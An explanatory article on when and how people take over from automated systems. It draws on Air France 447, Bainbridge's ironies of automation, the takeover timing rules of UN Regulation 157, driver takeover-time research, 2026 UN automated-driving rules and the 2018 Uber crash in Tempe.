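# When and how people should take over from automated systems in medicine, law and transport

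## What it means to hand control from a machine to a person

A transfer of control moves a task or a decision from an automated system to a person, or back again. Pilots and the operators of power stations and chemical plants have dealt with such transfers for decades. Doctors, judges and ordinary drivers now face them too, because software reads scans, scores defendants and steers cars. Someone has to decide when and how a person steps in. Some of the best-documented failed transfers come from aviation, where flight recorders let investigators reconstruct events second by second.

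### Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with the autopilot on and the captain away from the cockpit on his rest break. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents, describes what followed. At 2:10:05 universal time the measured airspeeds became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes used to measure them. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. One of the two copilots said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up, too hard and for too long. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected,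 killing all 228 people on board.

The crew had no warning before the autopilot disconnected, only an alarm and a light as it happened. The flight computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the fault display never identified those readings as the cause. When the pilots took over, the aircraft no longer had its usual protection against stalling, because the computers had switched to a backup mode. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. In less than a minute the aircraft had left its flight envelope, the range of speeds and angles in which it can fly safely. Later the stall alarm became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings that drive it. Lowering the nose, which was the correct move, therefore brought the alarm back.

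The original fault was small. The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, and a descent could still have recovered the aircraft even some seconds into the continuous stall warning. The BEA's review of earlier losses of airspeed in cruise suggests that the problem was not just two weak pilots. Those earlier crews had not applied the emergency manoeuvre either, and they too had tended to take the stall warning for a false alarm. They avoided an accident because their aircraft stayed close to their flight paths.

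Any transfer of control has four parts, and flight 447 had trouble with all of them:

1. The trigger is the condition that starts the transfer. Here it was the disagreement between airspeeds.
2. Notice is the time the person gets before having to act. Here it was zero.
3. Readiness covers skill, attention and a grasp of the situation. The copilots were startled and untrained for this case.
4. The default is what happens if nobody takes over, or nobody manages to. Here there was none, because an airliner in cruise cannot pull over.

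Most of the systems in medicine, law and road transport can be paused until a person is ready to take over. A car can stop, a clinic can hold a scan until a second doctor is free, and a court can adjourn.

### Who has to notice

Transfers also differ in whether the machine or the person must notice that one is needed. In some arrangements, the person may attend to something else until the system sends a takeover request, a signal that they must take over. In others, the person supervises the whole time and has to notice the need unprompted. In much of medicine and law, the machine only produces a score or a draft, and a person reviews each one before anyone acts on it. Takeover requests are only as reliable as the machine's ability to detect its own limits. Supervision leaves that detection to the person, who must stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens. Case-by-case review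 involves no sudden emergency, but a reviewer with four hundred outputs to get through may end up approving them all.

Carmakers and regulators describe these differences using SAE International's scale from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, ready to take control "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its operating domain (the roads, speeds and weather it was designed for). When it hands back control, it gives the driver, who may not be paying attention, some time to get ready, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021). At Level 4, the system never relies on a driver to take over. *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation...* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's driverless cars as the example.

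SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels of driving automation by the role each party is meant to perform, so a driver who ignores the road still has the role of driver. A system's level is therefore not evidence that people can perform their role at that level.

### When a transfer is worth making

The general rule is easy to state. Transfer control when

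L_machine(x) > L_person(x, t) + C

where x is the situation, L_machine is the expected loss if the machine carries on (each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added up), L_person is the expected loss if a person takes over, t is the notice that the person gets, and C is the cost of switching. In words: hand over when the machine is likely to do more damage than the person would, by more than the handover itself costs.

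The amount of notice a person gets matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car driving into heavy rain has a 2% chance of crashing if it stays in control. A driver with ten seconds to look up and assess the road has a 0.5% chance of crashing, a driver with one second has a 5% chance, and switching adds 0.1 percentage points in either case. Handing over therefore cuts the risk to 0.6% with ten seconds' notice but raises it to 5.1% with one second's, although the car's own risk is the same in both cases. If the car can also stop by itself at a 1% risk, stopping is the safest option with one second's notice, while handing over is still the safest with ten. The right trigger for a handover therefore depends on how much notice the person gets as well as on what the machine can do.

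Giving more notice leads to some needless requests. A system that must signal ten seconds ahead, the figure in UN rules for automated cars, has to act on a forecast, and some forecasts will be wrong. Each needless request incurs C again and probably makes the driver less willing to respond to the next one.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, derive conditions of this kind mathematically. In their model time runs in steps, and at each step either the person or the machine has control. The machine cannot take control from the person without consent. The person can try to take it from the machine, but the attempt goes through only with probability p, the "override propensity", a single number that stands in for trust, workload and alertness together. A takeover attempt costs the person h in attention and risk, and the machine's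 side of an agreed switch costs a. Write D for the amount by which future costs under the machine exceed future costs under the person. While the machine has control, the options compare as follows:

- An override attempt costs h for certain and gains D with probability p, so it beats doing nothing only if D is greater than h/p.
- An agreed handover costs h + a and gains D for certain, so it beats doing nothing if D is greater than h + a. This is the general rule again, with C = h + a.
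- The override attempt is cheaper than the agreed handover as long as D is no more than a/(1 − p).

An override can be the best choice only if some value of D, the gain from taking over, lies between h/p and a/(1 − p), which requires p ≥ h/(h + a). If the two switching costs, h and a, are equal, the person must be at least 50% likely to follow through. Below the threshold, Banik and Hovakimyan advise designers to alert the operator or reduce the switching costs. Because of the h/p term, the gain must be four times as large for an operator with p = 0.2 as for one with p = 0.8 before an attempt is worthwhile. A poorly supervised machine can therefore make worse errors before a takeover is justified.

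In simulations of a drone descending to a target height over three seconds, the method's policy had an average cost of 40.5 over 1,000 runs. This was 6% lower than with the person always in control (43.2) and 11% lower than with the machine always in control (45.6). (The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which contradicts its own results table.) The more useful result is that a cruder rule, which gives the person control whenever the tracking error passes a fixed limit, had a cost of 55.3, worse than never switching at all.

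The derivation depends on strong assumptions, however. The drone's motion is linear, the costs are quadratic, and the "person" is a second control algorithm with a hand-written schedule for p. Control passes at the next step, a tenth of a second later, and the simulated person flies as well in that step as in any other. The model doesn't include advance notice of the handover, which the crew of flight 447 lacked. The derivation gives the form of a sensible rule but no information yet about L_person for real people, whom Banik and Hovakimyan leave to future work.

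### Why the person may not be ready

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives the classic account of why L_person tends to be high just when a transfer comes. Writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks, she argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Two of these tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

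Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice again, making corrections that swing the process from one side of its target to the other. The pilot of flight 447 moved his sidestick from side to side almost to its stops, though the BEA attributes that to surprise and unusual handling at altitude rather than to lost skill as such. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has already gone wrong, so an operator whose skills have faded faces a harder task than usual.

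A person taking over also needs a mental picture of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Someone who has to act at once works from the bare minimum of information. The time it takes to build this picture is the main reason L_person falls as notice grows, and it suggests that for a complicated process, useful notice is measured in minutes.

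People detect less the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge cites work by Mackworth from 1950 for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for rare faults is humanly impossible and should be left to automatic alarms, but this does not settle who would notice a broken alarm. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. "Impossible" seems too strong as a general rule, because attention declines gradually and a busy road offers more to look at than a steady gauge. Still, the decline is a problem for any system that a person supervises, and it gets worse as the machine improves, because a better machine gives the person less to notice.

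Her remedies depend on how fast a process fails and whether it can be shut down. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. Some processes have to be kept stable because nobody can switch them off, and her example is an aircraft in flight. Where failure takes seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. When failure is slower, operators can use responses they have drilled on a simulator until they are automatic. She also pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

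The paper is a short argument that takes all its data from other people's studies, but it has remained relevant. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reviewed three domains that depend on complex technology to see where the same ironies persisted.

An attentive person can still make mistakes by trusting the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to do nothing because no alarm has sounded, or to do the wrong thing because the system recommended it. Flight 447 is a possible case of the latter. The autopilot had disconnected, but the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, kept disappearing and reappearing, and at a critical moment the bars indicated that the nose should go up. The BEA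 thinks that stress and workload led the pilot to trust the bars "independently of any other parameter", while the stall warning sounded. The written procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching off the flight director to prevent this, but nobody did so. The example is imperfect because the stall warning was also a machine output, so the pilot had two that conflicted.

### Why a neural network gives no reasons

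Bainbridge pointed out that for an operator to check a computer's reasoning, the computer must make decisions by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who suspects that the computer is wrong cannot trace its steps to find where they disagree. A program made of explicit rules can meet this requirement because it can list the rules it applied.

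A neural network cannot do this. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a scan, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function and repeats the process over many layers. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, to bring the final output closer to the right answer on known examples. Training does not require any single weight to stand for something a doctor would recognise, such as an irregular border, so an engineer can inspect every multiplication and still not find a premise to dispute.

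What comes out is usually a score. For a network that sorts scans into "cancer" and "no cancer", a standard last step takes the raw outputs z₁ and z₂ and computes

score₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

so that raw outputs of 2 and 0 become scores of 0.88 and 0.12. If the network is well calibrated, about 88 of every 100 scans with that score will turn out to show cancer. This is useful for deciding which cases to pass to a person, because it feeds directly into L_machine, and formulas for deferring scans to a doctor build on it. But it describes how often the network is right across many cases and gives no ground for the answer in this one. Two scans can both score 0.88, one because of a real lesion and the other because of a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. A doctor who sees nothing on the scan learns from the score that a disagreement exists, and gets no help in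 working out who is wrong.

The score can also mislead in cases unlike those on which its calibration was checked. The scores for "cancer" and "no cancer" always add up to one, so the system would give even a photograph of a cat some mixture of the two, possibly with high confidence. A system that uses its own score to decide when to request help may therefore fail to do so in the unfamiliar situations where L_machine is highest.

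Some newer systems produce reasons, or something that looks like them. A language model can write a justification on request, but it generates the justification by the same opaque arithmetic as its answer, so the words may not describe what determined the answer. Separate methods can colour the parts of a scan that most affected the output. The colouring does not show why those parts mattered, so the doctor still has to judge whether they contain a tumour.

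## Cars that ask the driver to take over

In a car at SAE Level 3, the person in the driver's seat is the fallback user. Where national traffic law permits, they may attend to something else until the car asks them to take over. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) prescribes this handover almost second by second. It covers vehicles that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, and the current one allows higher speeds only if the car can change lanes by itself on the way to a safe stop.

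While the system is on, it has to manage every situation itself, including its own failures, and avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The driver's job does not include preventing crashes at the last moment. If a system is approved for 130 km/h, its sensors must reach at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in a little over four seconds. Someone looking up from a film could do very little in that time, so the car must be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. Stopping takes about 130 metres at a braking rate of 5 m/s², the rate on which the regulation's sensor ranges are based.

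### What sets off a takeover request

UN rules call the takeover request a "transition demand". The main triggers are these:

- A planned event is one that the system knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds.
- An unplanned event is one that is likely to happen at some point but that the system cannot foresee. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling off a lorry. The request must come as soon as the system detects the event.
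- A failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation must lead to a request immediately.
- An unavailable driver also triggers a request. This includes a driver who leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt.

A firm press on a pedal or a deliberate use of the indicator also triggers a takeover request, even if the driver does not mean to complete the takeover.

Only a planned event comes with a guaranteed amount of notice. In other cases the notice depends on how early the system detects a problem, and this is probably the weakest point of the scheme. The regulation requires the system to recognise "all situations" in which it needs to hand back control, which is very hard to demonstrate. Continuous self-checks will detect a dead sensor. They are less likely to detect that the software has misread data from a working sensor, since its confidence may be as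 high as usual. Under the regulation, a single misperception of this kind should not cause a hazardous event, and it is up to the manufacturer to convince the testing body that its design achieves this.

A driver who is in the seat and belted may still be asleep. The system therefore has to check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, open eyes, a conscious movement of the head or body, or an input to a control that only the driver can reach. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two of these signs have each confirmed otherwise within the last 30 seconds. If the driver is judged unavailable, the system gives a distinctive warning, and if the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

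In the worst case the regulation allows, a driver could nod off just after the last confirmed sign of being awake, and the car could continue for 45 seconds, or about 1.6 kilometres at 130 km/h, before asking the driver to take over. The car drives itself throughout, so the delay is harmless unless something else goes wrong. If roadworks appear in that time, for example, the request will go to someone who has to wake up first. Even a driver who passes the test may be poorly prepared to take over, because blinking and head movements show that a person is conscious, and a conscious person may still be absorbed in a film.

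### From the request to a standstill

A takeover request begins with a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration, and the instruction includes a picture of hands on a steering wheel. Any film or game on the car's own displays must stop at once, but this requirement doesn't cover the driver's phone. Within four seconds, the warning must escalate and include a vibration or some other signal that the driver can feel, and it stays escalated until the request ends.

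The car keeps driving while it asks the driver to take over. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it. If the driver still has not responded, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, stopping itself with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. In a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power, failed brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, it may start immediately. This is also the only case in which the regulation accepts that the system may no longer meet its requirements, so the driver gets the least notice when the manoeuvre is least dependable.

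During the manoeuvre the car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², except for a very brief jolt to rouse the driver or after a severe failure. A hard shoulder is a better place to stop than a live lane, but a car that cannot change lanes has to stop in the one it is in. This is a nuisance in a traffic jam but dangerous on a motorway flowing at 130 km/h, which is presumably why the regulation requires the ability to change lanes above 60 km/h. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until they restart the engine.

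For a known motorway exit, these timings determine the latest point at which the request can come. A car that holds its speed v for t seconds and then brakes at a steady rate a covers a distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), a car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². The takeover request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, the total is about 201 metres.

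| After the request | What happens if the driver does nothing | Distance covered from 130 km/h | Distance covered from 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First warning; on-board films and games stop | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Stronger warning that the driver can feel | 144 m | 67 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Braking begins | 361 m | 167 m |
| 19.0 s from 130 km/h, 14.2 s from 60 km/h | Standstill | 524 m | 201 m |

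These minimum distances assume the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds. Braking from 130 km/h at a gentler 2 m/s² would double the stopping distance, so the request would have to come 687 metres before the exit. If the car slowed down during the ten seconds, the request could come closer to the exit.

When the driver puts a hand on the wheel, the system must confirm that they are attentive before it ends the request. A driver counts as attentive if their eyes are mainly on the road ahead or the mirrors, or if their head movements are mainly directed at the driving. This guards against someone who grabs the wheel when the alarm sounds but is still looking at a phone. However, a driver can also take control by holding the wheel and braking harder than the car is, and the regulation then requires no check of where they are looking. This exception is reasonable because a driver who has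 noticed something the car has missed needs to be able to act, but a frightened driver who has noticed nothing can take control in the same way. The system may weaken or block the driver's input only if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

When the system switches off, it must not automatically switch to a driver-assistance mode that keeps steering or controlling speed. Such a mode still needs a supervising driver, according to an EU legal text on EUR-Lex, and someone who felt the wheel turning could easily believe that the car was still driving itself. The regulation does allow some steering support that fades as the driver gets used to driving again, and emergency braking stays on.

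A December 2025 proposal from Germany and the UK, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, would permit a fallback to assisted driving under newer UN rules instead of banning it outright. Drivers would still have some assistance when they take over, whereas going from no driving at all to driving unaided is a big step at motorway speed. Whether the fallback is safer depends on how reliably drivers notice which mode they are in.

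### How long drivers take

Takeover time is how long a person needs to resume control after the request. Ten seconds is enough for most drivers in the published experiments. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers from 2010 to 2025. It cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and colleagues, which found an average of 2.72 seconds. At 130 km/h, an average driver would therefore have control back after about 98 metres, with more than 400 metres left before the exit in the example above.

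The time budget, which is the time between the request and the moment the system can no longer cope, has to be long enough for slow drivers, but average takeover times are a poor guide to how long they need. In Zhang's meta-analysis, the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. The longest mean exceeds the duration of the entire sequence in the table, so at 130 km/h the car would have stopped before the average driver in that study had taken over. Takeover times are also skewed to the right, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a minority taking much longer. Liang and colleagues cite both Zhang's meta-analysis and Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 simulator study for this pattern, and they warn against setting time budgets from the mean.

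Experiments that vary one condition at a time give some idea of what slows people down. All of these figures come from the review:

- Körber and colleagues (2016) tested urgent takeovers with an audible request. Younger drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density. Older drivers were about as fast as younger ones.
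- Li and colleagues (2018) had drivers read before a takeover that was not urgent. Younger drivers took 3.61 seconds and older drivers 4.33.
- Yoon and colleagues (2019) compared types of signal. Drivers on the phone took 2.56 seconds after a visual request alone and between 2.11 and 2.22 seconds when the car combined two or three kinds of signal.

The last result supports the UN requirement for at least two kinds of signal, although the gain is a few tenths of a second and drivers differ from one another by much more than that. Among Li's older readers, the standard deviation was 1.84 seconds. If their times were normally distributed, about 2% would need more than eight seconds. The share of very slow drivers would be higher if the distribution had a longer right-hand tail.

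Traffic had a larger effect than the phone in Körber's experiment, which suggests that drivers spend much of the takeover time working out what the other vehicles are doing. Researchers measure takeover time in different ways. Some stop timing when the driver puts their hands on the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first conscious input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues use the second definition, partly because two earlier studies found that the time people take to put their hands on the wheel hardly changes between situations. Reaching for the wheel seems to be close to a reflex, so it is little evidence that the driver has understood the traffic.

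The second definition is better but has a milder form of the same problem. A driver can turn the wheel two degrees in a panic, or look at the road ahead without noticing the motorcycle alongside. The UN attentiveness check relies on signs like these because a camera can detect them, although it cannot detect whether the driver knows what is in the next lane. A motorway is simpler and more familiar than the process plants Bainbridge wrote about, but a driver who is steering three seconds after looking up from a book probably doesn't yet have a full mental picture of it.

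Takeover times also differ between the laboratory and real cars. Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. The review puts the average at 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure in Zhang's meta-analysis. This does not show that ordinary owners will be as quick, because drivers testing a manufacturer's prototype are likely to be watching the road already. Participants in a simulator know that they cannot be hurt and that a takeover request is probably coming. Neither group is much like an owner who has used the system every day for a year without incident.

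### Too little notice and too much

The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers given little notice take over faster but overreact, such as by braking or swerving too hard, and drive worse overall. A short takeover time can therefore be a bad sign. More notice leads to steadier takeovers and fewer accidents, up to the point where drivers have done all they can to prepare.

Beyond that point, more notice stops helping and may do harm. A driver who gets a request long before anything is visibly wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Alertness can also fade while the driver waits, and cars that slow down or hand over earlier than necessary hold up the traffic behind them. The review describes an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget rises above the takeover time and get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. Because this is a qualitative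 summary of many different experiments, it doesn't place the peak at a specific number of seconds. The evidence that short time budgets worsen outcomes also seems more direct than the evidence that long ones do, since some of the studies found only that extra time didn't significantly improve safety.

Takeover time depends on the time budget, or how long drivers are given, which makes it hard to determine how much time they need. Zhang's meta-analysis found that drivers with longer budgets generally take longer to take over and do it better. If nearly everyone takes over within five seconds in an emergency, an engineer therefore cannot conclude that five seconds is enough, because those drivers had to respond that quickly. The review counts situations with eight seconds or less before a collision as highly urgent and those with 15 seconds or more as not urgent, so the ten seconds in the UN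 regulation would fall in between.

The remedy proposed by Liang and colleagues is a budget that adapts to the driver:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

If the buffer were five seconds (an invented figure), Li's older drivers, who were reading, would get 9.3 seconds on average, and Körber's younger drivers in light traffic would get 7.6. Adjusting the time to the driver is sensible, since no single figure suits both someone watching the road and someone reading a book. But it depends on predicting how long this driver will take today, and the predictions will be least reliable for unusual cases. A system that underestimates how long a slow driver needs could give them less time than a fixed rule would. The safest way to use such predictions would be to lengthen the fixed minimum for drivers who seem slow and never shorten it for those who seem fast.

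A car can adjust how much time it gives the driver to take over only if it can predict early enough that it will need help. Before a motorway exit, for example, it can give the driver either ten or twenty seconds. If a load falls off the lorry in front, it doesn't have that choice and has to handle the hazard itself.

### Who was driving when it crashed

Every vehicle approved under Regulation 157 carries a device that records handovers between the system and the driver. It logs each time the system switches on or off, each takeover request and the reason for it, the start of any emergency or minimum-risk manoeuvre, and any collision the car detects. It also logs whether the driver ended the automation with the button, the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator. Times must be accurate to within a second, and the entries must show the order of events even when several share a timestamp.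 Investigators can therefore usually tell whether the system was still on at impact.

The required entries do not include where the driver was looking or for how long. This matters for liability, or who pays after a crash. If the system is driving and the law lets the person read a book, it seems unfair to blame that person for not watching the road. The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, also argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. UN Regulation 157 covers vehicle approval and leaves the rules on drivers' conduct to others, so liability depends on national law.

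Liability is hardest to assign for crashes in the seconds around the handover. Before the driver responds, it is fairly clear, because the regulation requires the system to keep driving. Suppose instead that a driver takes the wheel two seconds after the request, looks at the road, and hits another car two seconds later. The recorder will show that the person was driving, but research on takeovers suggests they may not yet have understood what was around them. Moving all liability to the driver the instant the system switches off would also give manufacturers a reason to make the switch as easy and as early as the regulation allows. A fairer rule might depend on how long the driver had been back in control, though a recorder accurate to one second would be only just good enough to apply it.

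### New UN rules in 2026

Regulation 157 covers lane keeping on motorway-like roads. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving in general. The first is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement. Twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, voted for it and three abstained, according to the session report on *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The second is UN Regulation 185, under the 1958 agreement by which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

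Neither the global regulation nor Regulation 185 immediately changes what drivers may do. Countries that have signed the 1998 agreement are expected to start bringing all or part of the global regulation into national law, and any that decide they cannot must explain why in writing, according to the US road safety agency's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026). Regulation 185 is legally still a draft. A treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot come into force before late January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had suggested it would take about a month.

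The new rules divide automated driving features into two classes, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a company's summary of the official documents. ADSF-1 features need a fallback user who takes over on request. ADSF-2 features do not, and they include the driverless taxis that already carry passengers in some cities. Before an ADSF-1 feature hands over, it must verify that the user is ready, and if nobody responds, the car must bring itself to what the rules call a mitigated risk condition. Regulation 157 sets out broadly the same process. An SAE guidance proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), adds that after leaving their operating domain, features in both classes must aim to stop in a safe place and in compliance with traffic rules.

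The new texts change the method of regulation more than the outline. They rely less on fixed tests with a pass mark and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its "safety case", a documented argument that the system is safe. Japan's representative explained this to the World Forum in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach could suit takeovers well, because nothing in the research suggests that ten seconds is right for every car and every driver, and a manufacturer with good data on its own customers could justify something better.

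It could also let a manufacturer justify something worse. The overall standard is that the system must be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the US government that this comparison is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. It wants independent assessment of safety cases, since otherwise the manufacturer alone would decide whether its system is safe enough. It also asks that crash reports state whether the car had requested a takeover or begun a safe stop, and that companies report how many miles their systems drive. These last two requests would most improve the evidence on takeovers, because the best figures now come from simulators and a count of failed takeovers is hard to interpret without knowing how many succeeded.

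Some governments already want to tighten the handover provisions. In early October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, submitted amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. One would require the car to abandon the handover and stop safely if the user is not "suitably engaged" when the time runs out. Others would make warnings escalate when the user is slow to re-engage, and suspend films and games at the start of the handover. Regulation 157 already had the last two requirements, so the more general rules seem to have left out some useful detail.

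Another amendment, drafted in May 2026 and also on GlobalAutoRegs, concerns where the user has to look. Its five sponsors want to let the user look at several relevant areas, as a driver should when checking the mirrors before taking over, rather than the single area implied by "the" driving task relevant area. They would also require the user to have responded appropriately to the handover and to be physically positioned to operate the controls, instead of merely touching the wheel. A demonstrated response is closer to evidence of understanding than anything in Regulation 157, though much depends on what counts as appropriate.

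Two further proposals address the problem of notice. The first would make clear that an advance notification, telling the user to prepare for a handover, does not start the handover. A car could then tell the driver about an exit a minute ahead and request the handover later, giving the driver time to put the book away without an alarm that seems to come too early. The second would have the car reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and increase it again if the vehicle becomes unsafe. Under the switching rule given earlier, both would reduce the harm of handing over to a person who is not quite ready. A gradual transfer does make it harder to establish afterwards who was driving, because the driver and the car share control for a second or two.

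The recorder may also need attention. An amendment to the global regulation, proposed in May 2026 and also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have it save images from seven seconds before a crash to seven seconds after. If a crash came at the end of a ten-second takeover, the images would miss the first three seconds and would not show whether the driver was looking up then.

China has a national standard, GB 44721-2026, and a draft rule on liability. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the draft global one and adds more detailed provisions. Manufacturers that sell in both China and Europe may therefore have to meet two versions of the handover procedure.

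Mercedes-Benz has withdrawn Drive Pilot and BMW has withdrawn Personal Pilot L3, two of the best-known Level 3 systems for motorways, even though the rules have been expanding. The companies gave commercial reasons, citing the cost of the systems, the level of demand and the narrow range of conditions in which customers could use them. That range is narrow partly because of regulation, since a system limited to 60 km/h on a motorway is useful mainly in traffic jams. These reasons are not evidence of how well drivers took over. The withdrawals make that harder to study, because fewer ordinary owners will be using such systems on real roads, and a simulator cannot easily reproduce a takeover request that comes after months without a problem.

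## Cars the driver must watch: the Tempe crash and Tesla's Autopilot

At SAE Level 2, drivers cannot rely on a takeover request, so they must notice for themselves when the car is about to make a mistake. Companies testing driverless cars have given their safety drivers the same task, and one of these test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018.

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person on board, sat in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from left to right, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

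### The last six seconds

Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. It then predicted her path using her earlier positions and a "goal" that depended on what kind of object it classified her as. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably keep driving along it. Unknown objects had no goal, so the system assumed they would stay where they were.

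The flaw was that each change of classification made the system discard the object's earlier positions and treat it as new. Herzberg's classification kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the lane to the car's left |
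| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and driving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Even the correct classification might not have been enough, because the system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. To predict that one would cross, it had to keep classifying them as a pedestrian long enough to measure their movement. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency.

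The system then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay, called "action suppression", because it feared false alarms would cause needless hard braking. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid a crash within the system's braking limits. In that case the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown, since Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard just to soften a collision. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

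The limits on braking probably mattered more than the one-second delay. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the crash. Police tests found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but at low speed. Uber's software capped braking at 0.71 g and limited how quickly it could increase. Under those limits, the car would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h even if it had started braking without delay.

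Keeping a record of Herzberg's earlier positions would have helped much more. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history, account for jaywalkers and brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time.

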